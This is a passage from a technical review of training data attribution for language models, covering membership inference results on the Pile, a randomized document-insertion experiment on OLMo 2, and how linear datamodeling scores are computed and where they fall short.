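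Three results come closer. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (2022) used each example as its own query, so the score measures how much an example affects the model's loss on that same example. These scores separated members from non-members with a balanced accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00 on four target models. But the models had overfitted so badly that a baseline checking only whether the model classifies an example correctly got 0.90 to 0.98. Language models trained for a single pass over a huge corpus overfit far less.

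Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, included a document's own gradient, which training should shrink, as a baseline in thousands of experiments on the Pile's splits. Out of roughly 800 experiments for each model size, the baseline's AUC exceeded 0.55 in 14 with the 410-million-parameter Pythia, 54 with the 2.8-billion model and 31 with the 12-billion model. The highest AUC was 0.631.

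*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tested a diagnostic computed from a model's successive layers on Pythia checkpoints, whose exact training data is public. On 3,994 test texts, the AUC was about 0.505 for the 70-million and 1-billion-parameter models and 0.508 for the 410-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models. All four results are compatible with chance, and none was clearly better than baselines that ignore the model.

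None of the three studies scored documents against a separate query, as attribution methods do. Their results suggest that a single document leaves a faint trace in a pretrained language model, and the much larger literature on membership inference supports this.

### What membership inference found on the Pile

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran the central study, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, and released their data and code as a benchmark called MIMIR. For each of seven Pile sources, they drew 1,000 members from the training split and 1,000 non-members from the test split. They used documents of more than 100 words and cut them to at most 200. They also removed any non-member with more than 80% of its 13-word sequences in the training data.

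They ran five attacks. The simplest uses the model's loss on a text. The second subtracts the loss of another language model, called the reference model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. The third compares the loss with the text's compressed file size, the fourth compares it with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, and the fifth uses only the text's least likely tokens.

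No attack against the deduplicated Pythia models scored 0.6 or higher on any source except GitHub. On a sample from the whole Pile with the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss attack scored 0.513 and the reference attack 0.558. Scores improved a little with model size. Meeus and colleagues tested later attacks on the same benchmark without GitHub, and these did no better. Attacks that combine evidence over an entire research paper also stayed close to chance.

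Duan and colleagues attribute part of this to the amount of text and part to training on it only once. In a separate set of models with 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 55 billion tokens in total, attacks improved steadily as the number of passes over the data rose from one to 14.

These results don't prove that training on a document once has no effect on the model. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents at random into OLMo 2's training and measured a clear average effect, yet attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge recent work in which stronger attacks succeeded against pretrained models, but those attacks required training many reference models. The near-chance results show that one document's effect is hard to detect from a single finished model, which is what most attribution methods have to do.

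### Copies on both sides of the split

A random split makes the two groups alike, but held-out documents can still share much of their text with the training split. Duan and colleagues measured the share of seven-word sequences in each held-out document that also appear somewhere in the training split. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for PubMed Central, 62.3% for court opinions and 76.9% for GitHub. Much of this overlap is ordinary repetition, such as common phrases, licence texts and standard code, and some comes from near-duplicates.

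Near-duplicates across the splits undermine the control for attribution, which assumes that held-out documents contributed nothing to the model. If the test split contains a press release and the training split contains the same release with another date, the held-out copy's content did contribute, through the training copy. A method that ranks the held-out copy first is marked wrong even though it found the right text.

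Membership attacks react differently to near-copies. Duan and colleagues replaced a few tokens of training documents with random ones and ran the loss attack on the results. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real non-members as trained, the attack flagged none of the altered documents, even when only one token had changed. The random token raises the loss by more than training had lowered it. An attribution method would probably still give such a copy a high score, which would be more useful for most purposes.

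The obvious remedy is to discard held-out documents that overlap with the training data. Duan and colleagues applied a strict filter, keeping only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training split, and the attacks worked much better. Meeus and colleagues then ran their word-counting classifier on both the original and filtered splits. For each split, the table gives the AUC of the classifier and of the best of the five attacks on the 12-billion-parameter model.

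| Source | Best attack, mild filter (Duan and colleagues) | Word counts only, mild filter (Meeus and colleagues) | Best attack, strict filter (Duan and colleagues) | Word counts only, strict filter (Meeus and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.677 | 0.580 |
| Pile-CC | 0.582 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.539 |
| PubMed Central | 0.559 | 0.508 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.555 | 0.501 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
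| GitHub | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.908 | 0.860 |

After strict filtering, the split was no longer random. The remaining non-members were unusual documents that resembled nothing in the training data, and a classifier could recognise them by vocabulary alone. Even the mild filter had this effect on GitHub, the one source where attacks had seemed to work, so their success there is little evidence that they detected training. Duan and colleagues had warned that the strict filter changes the comparison and advised against altering benchmarks this way.

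Subtracting the blind result from the attack's result doesn't isolate the effect of membership. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports both for six Pile sources. On four of them, the blind AUC was 0.71 to 0.86, and the new attack's AUC was 0.05 to 0.12 higher on the smallest Pythia model. Some of that margin may come from membership. But a language model's loss also reflects much more about a text than a word count does, so an attack that uses it could just be better at detecting differences between members and non-members that have nothing to do with training.

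Removing duplicates from only one split also causes a subtler problem. Wang and colleagues consider two near-identical documents on a rare subject. If both fall in the training split, deduplication removes one, but if both fall in the held-out split and the filter compares held-out text only with training text, both survive. Such pairs are then more common among the non-members. The deduplicated Pythia models have this problem because EleutherAI did not deduplicate the held-out splits. The sound procedure is to deduplicate the whole corpus before splitting it, but nobody can do that for a model that has already been trained.

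### Other ways to draw the two groups

The data order provides a way round this. Wang and colleagues used deduplicated Pythia models at step 97,000, shortly before the end of their first pass over the data. They treated sequences from earlier steps as members and sequences from the next 1,500 steps as non-members. Both groups had gone through the same deduplication and shuffle, so they differed only in their position in the training order. The test must use the step-97,000 checkpoint because the final model was trained on both groups.

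Four kinds of blind classifier got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on these groups. Six published attacks on five Pythia sizes got between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance. A similar split for OLMo 7B gave 0.490 to 0.521. Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, had used checkpoints to build a test for OLMo, but Wang and colleagues note that they didn't check it with blind classifiers. This design is probably the best available for attribution. It works for any model with public data, order and checkpoints, even if the developers never set aside a held-out split. However, near-duplicates that survived deduplication can still fall on both sides of the split.

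Chen and colleagues kept the Pile's original splits and varied how they drew documents from them. They cut documents to a fixed length, used only whole documents within a fixed length range, or set the range separately for each source. Across different sources, lengths, model sizes and random seeds, they ran 4,860 experiments on Pythia for each attack, plus 900 on OLMo. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52. Cutting documents gave the lowest AUCs and source-specific ranges gave the highest, so the sampling method alone can make an attack look better or worse.

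A small share of their experiments had an AUC above 0.55, and they treat these as real cases where attacks work. But they allowed samples as small as 100 documents per group, and at that size about one experiment in nine would pass 0.55 by luck. The highest value on Pythia, 0.806, is too high to be luck, but it could reflect either memorised text or an unbalanced sample. Jiang and colleagues address sample imbalance by drawing documents of all lengths uniformly, removing duplicates within and between the groups at several strengths, and applying formal statistical tests for differences that simpler checks miss.

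Researchers can also build matched groups after the fact. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OLMo-Detect* for OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected non-members with little overlap with the training data, then searched for members with similar dates, quality and word frequencies. A word-counting classifier averaged exactly 0.50. The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples averaged 0.68 overall but only 0.59 on pretraining text, and curated mathematics problems were by far the easiest to detect. The blind check is weaker than it sounds, because they chose members with matching word frequencies, so a classifier that counts words was almost bound to fail. The groups could still differ in word order or style.

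### Deciding about a thousand documents at once

A score that is useless for judging one document can still reveal a difference between large groups of trained and untrained documents. Suppose such a score follows a bell curve in both groups and has an AUC of 0.53. The group averages then differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 documents in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 tries.

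Maini and colleagues built a test on this principle, called dataset inference. They imagine an author who suspects that a company trained on her published books, and who also has unpublished drafts that the company can't have seen. The test computes 52 membership scores for each text in both groups. It fits a linear model on half of the texts to separate the groups by their scores, then applies the model to the other half and tests whether its average output differs between the groups.

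On Pythia-12B, with 1,000 texts per group, the test distinguished training from validation text in all 20 Pile sources tested, with p-values of 0.01 or less. For more than half of the sources, about 100 texts were enough. When one part of the validation split was compared with another, every p-value was above 0.5, so there were no false alarms. That result depends partly on how the scores were prepared, since three of the six procedures tried gave a false alarm for at least one source.

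The comparison within the validation split also cannot reveal differences between the training and validation texts that are unrelated to training, because both halves come from the validation split. The linear model would exploit any such difference it found. The AUCs of individual attacks on the 20 sources give some reason for concern, as they ranged from 0.30 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.30 means that the validation texts looked more like training data than the training texts did, which memorisation can't explain. Running the same test with a model that never trained on the Pile would show whether such differences contributed to the result, since the test should find nothing if they did not.

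Researchers could apply the same averaging to attribution. Comparing the absolute scores of thousands of trained and untrained documents would show whether a method responds to training at all, even if the AUC is barely above 0.5. The comparison wouldn't show which trained documents mattered for a given query.

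## Inserting documents at random into an official training run

The published splits show which documents a model trained on, but measuring how those documents affected it requires a second model trained without them. Banaei and colleagues obtained such a pair by repeating the mid-training stage of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B and deciding by coin flip which documents to insert. They were studying membership inference and tested no attribution method, but their measurements show the size of the effects that such methods are meant to estimate.

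### Two runs and 7,814 coin flips

Mid-training took 23,852 steps, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, while the learning rate (which scales each parameter change) fell steadily to zero. Banaei and colleagues followed Ai2's data order but replaced 24,081 chunks, about 0.2% of the total, and left the content and position of the others unchanged. Ai2's own run with the same seed served as the control, so they needed only one new run.

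The inserted documents were mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Within each source, Banaei and colleagues grouped candidates by length, sorted them by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired neighbours. A coin flip for each of the 7,814 pairs decided which document to insert and which to hold out. Paired documents can still differ, but because the choice is random, the differences tend to cancel over many pairs.

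Banaei and colleagues based their main results on 4,832 pairs that passed their search for overlaps with the training data and whose inserted document appeared only once. They used other pairs to study repeated documents and edited versions of Wikipedia pages the model had already learned.

This design can fail when the inserted and held-out documents differ in format, as they did in one group of 278 pairs. Banaei and colleagues inserted one paper from each pair as LaTeX source but held out the other as text extracted from a PDF file. The control model had trained on neither, so its AUC for separating them should have been about 0.5. The difference in format raised it to 0.84, and they left the group out of their pooled results.

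The two runs also differ in ways unrelated to the data. Ai2 used 256 GPUs, while the repeat used 16 and different software for the attention layers. Such changes affect how the arithmetic is rounded, so small differences between the two models may not come from the inserted documents.

### From two likelihoods to one effect

Let L(d) be the average log-probability that a model assigns to each token of document d, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The document's gain is

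gain(d) = L_treated(d) − L_control(d)

where the treated model is the one trained with the insertions. The effect of inserting a document is the average over all pairs of

gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)

Loss is negative log-probability, so the gain has the same form as Koh and Liang's removal effect, with the document as both the training example and the query.

Here is one pair with invented numbers:

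| Document | L under control | L under treated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A, inserted | −2.500 | −2.435 | +0.065 |
| Paper B, held out | −2.520 | −2.478 | +0.042 |

Neither model trained on paper B, so B's gain must come from the other inserted documents or from the differences in hardware and software. A similar amount of paper A's gain probably has the same causes. Subtracting B's gain from A's gives an estimate of 0.023 for the effect of training on A. Without B, the estimate would have been 0.065, nearly three times as large.

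The coin flips make the average across pairs reliable, but the difference within a single pair is only a rough estimate, since the other inserted documents may have shifted A and B by different amounts.

### The effect of one exposure

Inserting a document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), or about 2% more probability for each token. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. If insertion had no effect, each pair's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so Banaei and colleagues flipped the signs at random 100,000 times. They never got an average as large as the real one.

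The differences also varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect. Random variation between seeds explains about 12% of that variance, and the limited number of tokens in each document explains about 17%. Much of the rest must come from two sources that the experiment can't separate. Some documents may have affected the model more than others, and the thousands of other insertions may have shifted the two documents in a pair unequally.

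The average may also be somewhat high for ordinary training text, because Banaei and colleagues placed every inserted document at the start of a 4,096-token context window and scored it in the same position, whereas documents in normal training can begin anywhere in a window. The figure comes from one fairly small model and from roughly the last 1% of its training. The experiment doesn't show the effect of a document seen early in pretraining, which would have trillions of tokens after it.

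### Documents that neither run trained on

The held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token although neither model had trained on them. Training once on an arXiv paper added only 0.0232, so most of an inserted paper's total gain came from something other than training on that paper. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066.

Banaei and colleagues call this spillover, meaning that training on some documents makes the model better at predicting related ones. Two of Ai2's runs with different seeds differed by an average of only 0.0001 on text from outside the training data, so the seed can't explain the shift. The hardware and software differences could account for part of it, but arXiv supplied 90% of the inserted tokens and had the largest shift, which suggests that the inserted data caused it. Among the smaller sources, more inserted tokens did not consistently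 come with a larger shift.

Spillover can ruin a comparison if the documents aren't matched. Banaei and colleagues compared held-out StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

Speck and Shepard (2026) ran into a similar problem in a much smaller experiment, reported in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. For each seed, they left one model's training data unchanged and replaced a single row of one batch for the other three, each time with a different 194-token passage. By the end of training, the altered models differed from the unaltered model with the same seed by 0.0522 nats, even on a passage they had never trained on. Speck and Shepard therefore compared the altered models with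 each other, so that they wouldn't mistake this shared drift for an effect of the passage.

Spillover also means that the +0.0221, measured with thousands of other documents inserted, may differ from the effect of inserting a document alone. Two earlier studies looked for interference between simultaneous insertions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at random. Three smaller models, each with only one of these kinds of insertion, behaved like the model that had all of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside one OLMo 2 training run and found negligible interactions. Both results suggest that insertions of different kinds interfere little with each other, but Banaei and colleagues found their largest shift among documents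 of the same kind.

### One document or thirteen pairs

Banaei and colleagues used the gain as a membership score to test whether the effect identifies individual documents. Its AUC was 0.767, far higher than that of attacks that use only the finished model. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it flagged only 3.8% of members. If an investigator screened 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

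Part of the difficulty comes from using one threshold for all sources. Spillover raised the scores of held-out arXiv papers, so the threshold had to be high, and few StackExchange posts reached it. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 16.5% of members overall, including 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Adjusting each score for the noise in its tokens raised the overall figure to 31.4%. These higher figures are less certain, because Banaei and colleagues had planned to use only the plain score and each source's threshold was based on few non-members.

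Training on a group of documents is much easier to detect than training on a single one. At the usual 5% significance level, 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection four times out of five (80% power), because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The average effect of 0.0221 is only 0.7 times the standard error for one pair (0.0309), but 2.6 times the standard error for 13 pairs (0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086).

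The figure of 13 pairs depends on having a good control model and held-out documents from the same source. Using Ai2's run from another seed as the control raises it only to 14, but using the publicly available checkpoint from before mid-training raises it to 87. A larger collection doesn't fix a bad match between trained and held-out documents, because spillover shifts all the documents from one source in the same direction.

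### Repetition, forgetting and later training

The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. For arXiv papers it was 0.0232 with one copy, 0.0802 with four, 0.1593 with eight and 0.7258 with 32. Placing four copies close together, within 1% of the run, gave 0.0757, about the same as spreading them out. This suggests that deleting one of eight copies would remove roughly an eighth of their effect on the text itself, which supports the common practice of adding up the scores of exact copies. These results don't show that the effects of different documents add up. The share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 79% with eight, but these percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

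The model partly forgot the inserted documents, and it forgot the early ones more. Documents inserted before step 4,000 had an effect of 0.0843 at its measured peak, and 21% of that remained at the end of training. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the peak was 0.0217 and 82% remained. Both groups therefore finished at about 0.018, so the forgetting is visible only in the earlier checkpoints. Early documents changed the model more at first because the learning rate was higher, but more training followed and reduced their effect. The true peaks were higher than the measured ones, since the first available checkpoint came about 500 steps after the insertion on average.

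This near-perfect cancellation depends on how the learning rate fell. In the 1-billion-parameter models that Wei and colleagues trained from scratch, text inserted only in the first quarter of training left no sign of memorisation at the end, while text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. Speck and Shepard found that 50 steps after the insertion, models predicted the passage they had been trained on better by 0.039 or 0.044 nats, depending on the passage. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. But with eight seeds, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.025 nats for one passage and 0.079 for the other, so they could have missed an effect of 0.0221.

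An attribution score therefore needs to be tied to a specific point in training. TracIn, for example, uses several checkpoints, so it could give an early document a high score for its large initial effect even though most of that effect later disappeared. Such a score may accurately describe the document's effect at the time but not its effect on the finished model.

Banaei and colleagues also put both models through Ai2's post-training recipe, which turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained, but the effects for individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32. Noise in the pairs would lower the correlation even if nothing had changed, but the low value is still a reason not to assume that a ranking of documents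 computed on a base model also holds for the assistant built from it.

### What the effect sizes imply for attribution

Banaei and colleagues did not test any attribution method, so the conclusions that follow are inferences. The most important is that claims about single documents are harder to verify than claims about groups, and probably harder than the membership results alone suggest. The experiment measured each document's effect on its own text, where that effect is probably largest, whereas attribution usually concerns a document's effect on other text.

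Banaei and colleagues inserted about 3,000 arXiv documents, and held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token. As a rough estimate, if the inserted documents caused all of that gain in equal shares, each contributed about 0.000014 nats per token, or 1/1,700 of a paper's effect on itself. Changing the seed moves the score of a typical document by about 0.0075, more than 500 times as much as that contribution. It would take nearly 300,000 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error for one query to the size of the contribution. Real contributions are surely unequal, and a few close relatives of the query may matter far more than the average. For most documents, though, no practical experiment could confirm or refute the attribution score.

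Researchers who remove single documents from the training data of small models meet the same problem. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 runs of GPT-2 small to measure the effects of removing 50 passages, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024. For each of 50 seeds, one run used all the passages and 50 runs each left out one. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.36 for one attribution method and 0.40 for the other, both well above chance.

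Even a precise average can miss part of a document's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing one model from a range of possible models. In a small regression problem, the paper identifies a data point whose removal hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

Changing many documents at once makes the effect easier to see. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on random subsets of their data and compared the variance due to the subset with the variance due to the seed. The seed contributed 0.19 and 0.39 times as much variance as the subset for two text models, but 3.43 times as much for an image classifier. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence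 Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted and actual effects of removing groups correlated well on a range of real datasets, even when the predicted effect sizes were far off.

But a correct prediction for a group doesn't validate the scores of its members. A method that gave every arXiv paper the same score could correctly predict that removing them all would make a model worse at arXiv text, without showing which papers mattered. Someone who wants to pay authors by score needs evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

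The OLMo 2 experiment could be used to test attribution at the group level. Banaei and colleagues plan to release the treated checkpoints and the list of inserted documents. A tester could treat each held-out document as a query, add up a method's scores for all the inserted documents, and compare the total with the gain measured on that held-out document. A single pair of runs would provide thousands of measured gains for this comparison. The comparison would have to stay within one source, because a method could otherwise do well just by recognising arXiv papers.

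## How well scores predict the results of retraining

Leaving one document out of a training run usually changes the model too little to measure, so researchers test attribution methods by leaving out many at once. "TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" (2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard measure.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used *dattri*, their software library and benchmark, to compare four families of methods on LDS and on the removal of single examples. On neural networks, no method predicted single removals better than random. Most did better than random on LDS, and TRAK did much better.

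### Calculating the score

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, often 100 or more, each usually containing half of the documents.
2. Train a model on each subset with the same procedure and measure its loss on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the documents it contains. The sum is the method's prediction of how well that model will do.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted result and by measured result, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
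5. Repeat for other queries and take the average.

Suppose a method gives four documents the scores a = 0.5, b = 0.3, c = 0.1 and d = −0.2. A researcher trains models on four pairs of these documents and measures each model's gain, which is how much lower its loss on the query is than that of a model trained on none of the four.

| Subset | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
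|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c | 0.6 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| b, d | 0.1 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| c, d | −0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for M subsets is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (M(M² − 1))

Here the method swapped the top two subsets, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With only four subsets, a random ordering would reach 0.8 or more one time in six.

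LDS depends only on the order of the predictions. Adding 1 to every document's score would raise every predicted gain by 2 and leave the LDS at 0.8, but document d would then appear to help the model instead of harming it. When all subsets are the same size, LDS can therefore test only whether a method ranks documents correctly relative to each other, not whether it gets the sign of a score right.

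The test also can't check each score separately, so a low LDS doesn't show which scores are wrong. A typical experiment has thousands of documents and a few hundred retrained models, so many different lists of scores would give exactly the same predictions. A method can't use this to raise its LDS, because it computes its scores without access to the subsets.

### Effects that a sum cannot represent

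Adding up scores assumes that a document has the same effect whatever else is in the training data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that individual scores do not retain all the joint effects of documents, so quite different joint effects can produce the same scores and the same predictions.

Near-duplicates can make leave-one-out scores fail to predict the results of retraining on random subsets. Suppose a corpus holds two copies of a press release. Either copy lowers the loss on a query by 0.4, and having both is no better than having one. Removing one copy from the full corpus changes nothing, so the correct leave-one-out score for each is zero. But about a quarter of random halves of the corpus contain neither copy, and models trained on those halves have a loss on the query that is 0.4 higher, which scores of zero can't predict. The best additive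 scores would be 0.2 for each copy.

Retraining on random halves of the corpus measures a document's average effect when half of the other documents are missing, which isn't quite the effect of removing it from the full corpus. Leaving out a smaller share brings the measurement closer to that effect but makes document effects harder to distinguish from noise.

### Two ways of averaging

Vary and colleagues follow the usual definition, correlating predicted and measured results across subsets for each query and then averaging over queries. Kreer and colleagues instead give a formula that correlates predicted and measured losses across queries for each retrained model, then averages over models.

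The two can give opposite results from the same numbers. Here is an extreme case with invented losses:

| | Subset 1, predicted | Subset 1, measured | Subset 2, predicted | Subset 2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Query B | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The method correctly predicts that query B will have the higher loss for each subset, so the correlation across queries is 1. But it ranks the wrong subset as better for each query, so the correlation across subsets is −1. Its predictions correctly reflect that query B is harder, but they reverse the effect of the training data.

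Some texts are hard for every model, so a correlation across queries can be high even if the scores contain no information about which documents helped. A correlation across subsets avoids this because it never compares one query with another. Linear datamodeling scores (LDS) from papers that correlate across queries are therefore not comparable with those from papers that correlate across subsets.

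### Cost and noise

LDS takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining many models. For GPT-2 alone, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned 8,000 models, using 20 seeds for each of 400 subsets. *RL-IF* (2026), on reinforcement learning, describes the effects of single examples as too noisy to validate directly, so it instead removed 100 subsets and retrained 32 times for each. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) avoided this retraining by reusing 100 subsets that another project had released, along with the losses of the models trained on them.

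Researchers need several runs per subset because the seed also changes the result. Most tests are meant to compare the predictions with the average result over seeds, but a researcher who trains once per subset sees that average plus noise. Vary and colleagues give the size of the resulting error:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the subset, and R is the number of runs per subset. The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but it holds approximately for rank correlation too. With the values of λ that they measured, it gives the highest LDS that a perfect predictor of the average could reach:

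| Model and data | λ | Ceiling with one run per subset | Ceiling with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text classification | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Training on more subsets doesn't raise these ceilings. An LDS of 0.4 would be mediocre for GPT-2 but close to the maximum for the image classifier with one run per subset.

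Vary and colleagues propose estimating the variance due to the seed from as few as two runs per subset and correcting for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a bias that arises when there are few subsets. On the image classifier, 32 subsets with the correction gave results as accurate as 96 without it.

Attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model the method uses and, for some methods, on a random projection. Averaging scores over several models reduces this noise. With scores averaged over ten models and results averaged over five seeds, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.464 on GPT-2.

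### Four methods on the same task

Quirke and colleagues used their Bergson software to compare four methods on one task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, retrained it 400 times, and averaged the LDS over 50 test passages.

| Method | LDS, with 95% interval | Pairs of retrained models in the right order (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 93% |
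| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 57% |

The last column estimates how often the scores would correctly predict which of two retrained models does better on a query, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It is calculated from the Pearson correlations that Quirke and colleagues also report, assuming that predictions and results together follow a bell curve. Vary and colleagues found this to be a close approximation in similar tests.

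All four methods did better than chance, and the intervals are narrow enough to make the ranking on this task secure. But EK-FAC and TrackStar, the two that can best handle many queries over a large corpus, did only a little better than chance. Quirke and colleagues link TrackStar's low score to the fact that it compresses gradients, while EK-FAC used uncompressed ones. TrackStar also scales gradients to equal length, which probably lowers its score too, because this discards information about the size of the effects that the test adds together.

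MAGIC did much better because it differentiates through the entire actual training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the resulting derivative the metagradient. One metagradient gives predictions for all subsets, but each new query needs its own.

EK-FAC's 0.257 here is much lower than the 0.464 that Vary and colleagues obtained, although both tests used GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. The tests differed in training settings, in how many models EK-FAC's scores were averaged over, and in what the method had to predict.

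### One particular run or the average run

LDS can test predictions about the average run or about one particular run with fixed starting parameters and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the second kind, and Quirke and colleagues followed their set-up. Bergson's trainer removes a document by setting its loss to zero, which leaves the data order and the rest of each batch unchanged.

| Test | The same in every retraining | Differs between retrainings | What a high LDS shows |
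|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues, GPT-2 | Pretrained parameters, data order | Documents | The scores predict changes to this one run |
| Vary and colleagues, GPT-2 | Pretrained parameters | Documents, plus data order and dropout averaged over seeds | The scores predict the average result of this fine-tuning recipe |
| Vary and colleagues, ResNet-9 | Training recipe | Documents, plus starting parameters and data order averaged over seeds | The scores predict the average result of training from scratch |

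(Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.)

MAGIC could reach 0.983, above the ceiling of 0.85 given in the table for GPT-2 with one run per subset, because that ceiling applies to methods that predict the average over seeds. MAGIC predicts the particular run, including the part of the result that depends on its data order. EK-FAC can't predict that part because it uses only the final parameters, without information about the order. Some of the gap between them in Bergson's test therefore comes from comparing predictions with particular runs instead of the average over seeds.

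Someone investigating why a deployed model gives a bad answer needs to know how the training data affected that particular model. Someone choosing data for the next model, or setting a general price for a publisher's articles, needs an effect that would appear again with another seed. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that the single-model problem is harder, because anyone who could solve it perfectly could average the predictions over many runs to get the average effect. Knowing only the average effect isn't enough to predict the effect on a single model.

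Averaging over seeds can also hide an effect of removing a document. In the distributional view of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removal can make predictions more variable from run to run without changing their average. LDS with averaged seeds would count a score of zero as correct for such a document.

### Pythia-14M, and a result that changed with the seed

Kreer and colleagues ran an LDS test on Pythia-14M, a model from an open suite. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the step-45,000 checkpoint, each on a random half of 4,096 sequences, then measured the losses on 256 other sequences. They label the task WikiText, but the sequences were English Wikipedia passages from the Pile.

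| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence functions | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The spreads are large, so the small difference between the top two is weak evidence that EK-FAC's use of curvature helped. The figure for Bayesian influence functions is the best from a wide search over settings, so it probably overstates the method's performance. Kreer and colleagues expect better samplers to close the gap.

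Even the higher scores are weak evidence about attribution. Each copy trained for only eight steps, making one pass over about 2,048 sequences in batches of 256. The 100 models must have been nearly identical, and under Kreer and colleagues' formula, the score would then depend mostly on which queries were hard for all of them. Pythia's pretraining data also included Wikipedia, so the model had probably already been trained on some of these passages. Leaving such a passage out of fine-tuning doesn't produce a model that was never trained on it.

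Kreer and colleagues ran their more extensive experiment with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs, repeating the whole procedure, including the retraining, with five seeds. EK-FAC, gradient similarity and Bayesian influence functions gave consistent results within each seed, but the linear datamodeling score (LDS) varied substantially between seeds. They conclude that either LDS is not a reliable measure or influence functions do not capture the real effects of individual examples.

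Vary and colleagues later measured high seed noise for a ResNet-9 on the same photographs, which supports the first explanation, at least for this kind of model. All methods tested within one seed are compared with the same noisy retraining results, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together. Kreer and colleagues also computed attribution scores on a model that had made eight passes over the data, while the retrained models made only one, so the scores came from a somewhat different training procedure than the one whose results they were used to predict. Comparisons between methods on the same retrained models are more reliable than the absolute values.

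### From a short window to a whole training run

MAGIC's near-perfect score came from fine-tuning experiments. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single arithmetic facts, verbal procedures and computer code. The queries were two-step problems whose order of operations never appeared in the training data.

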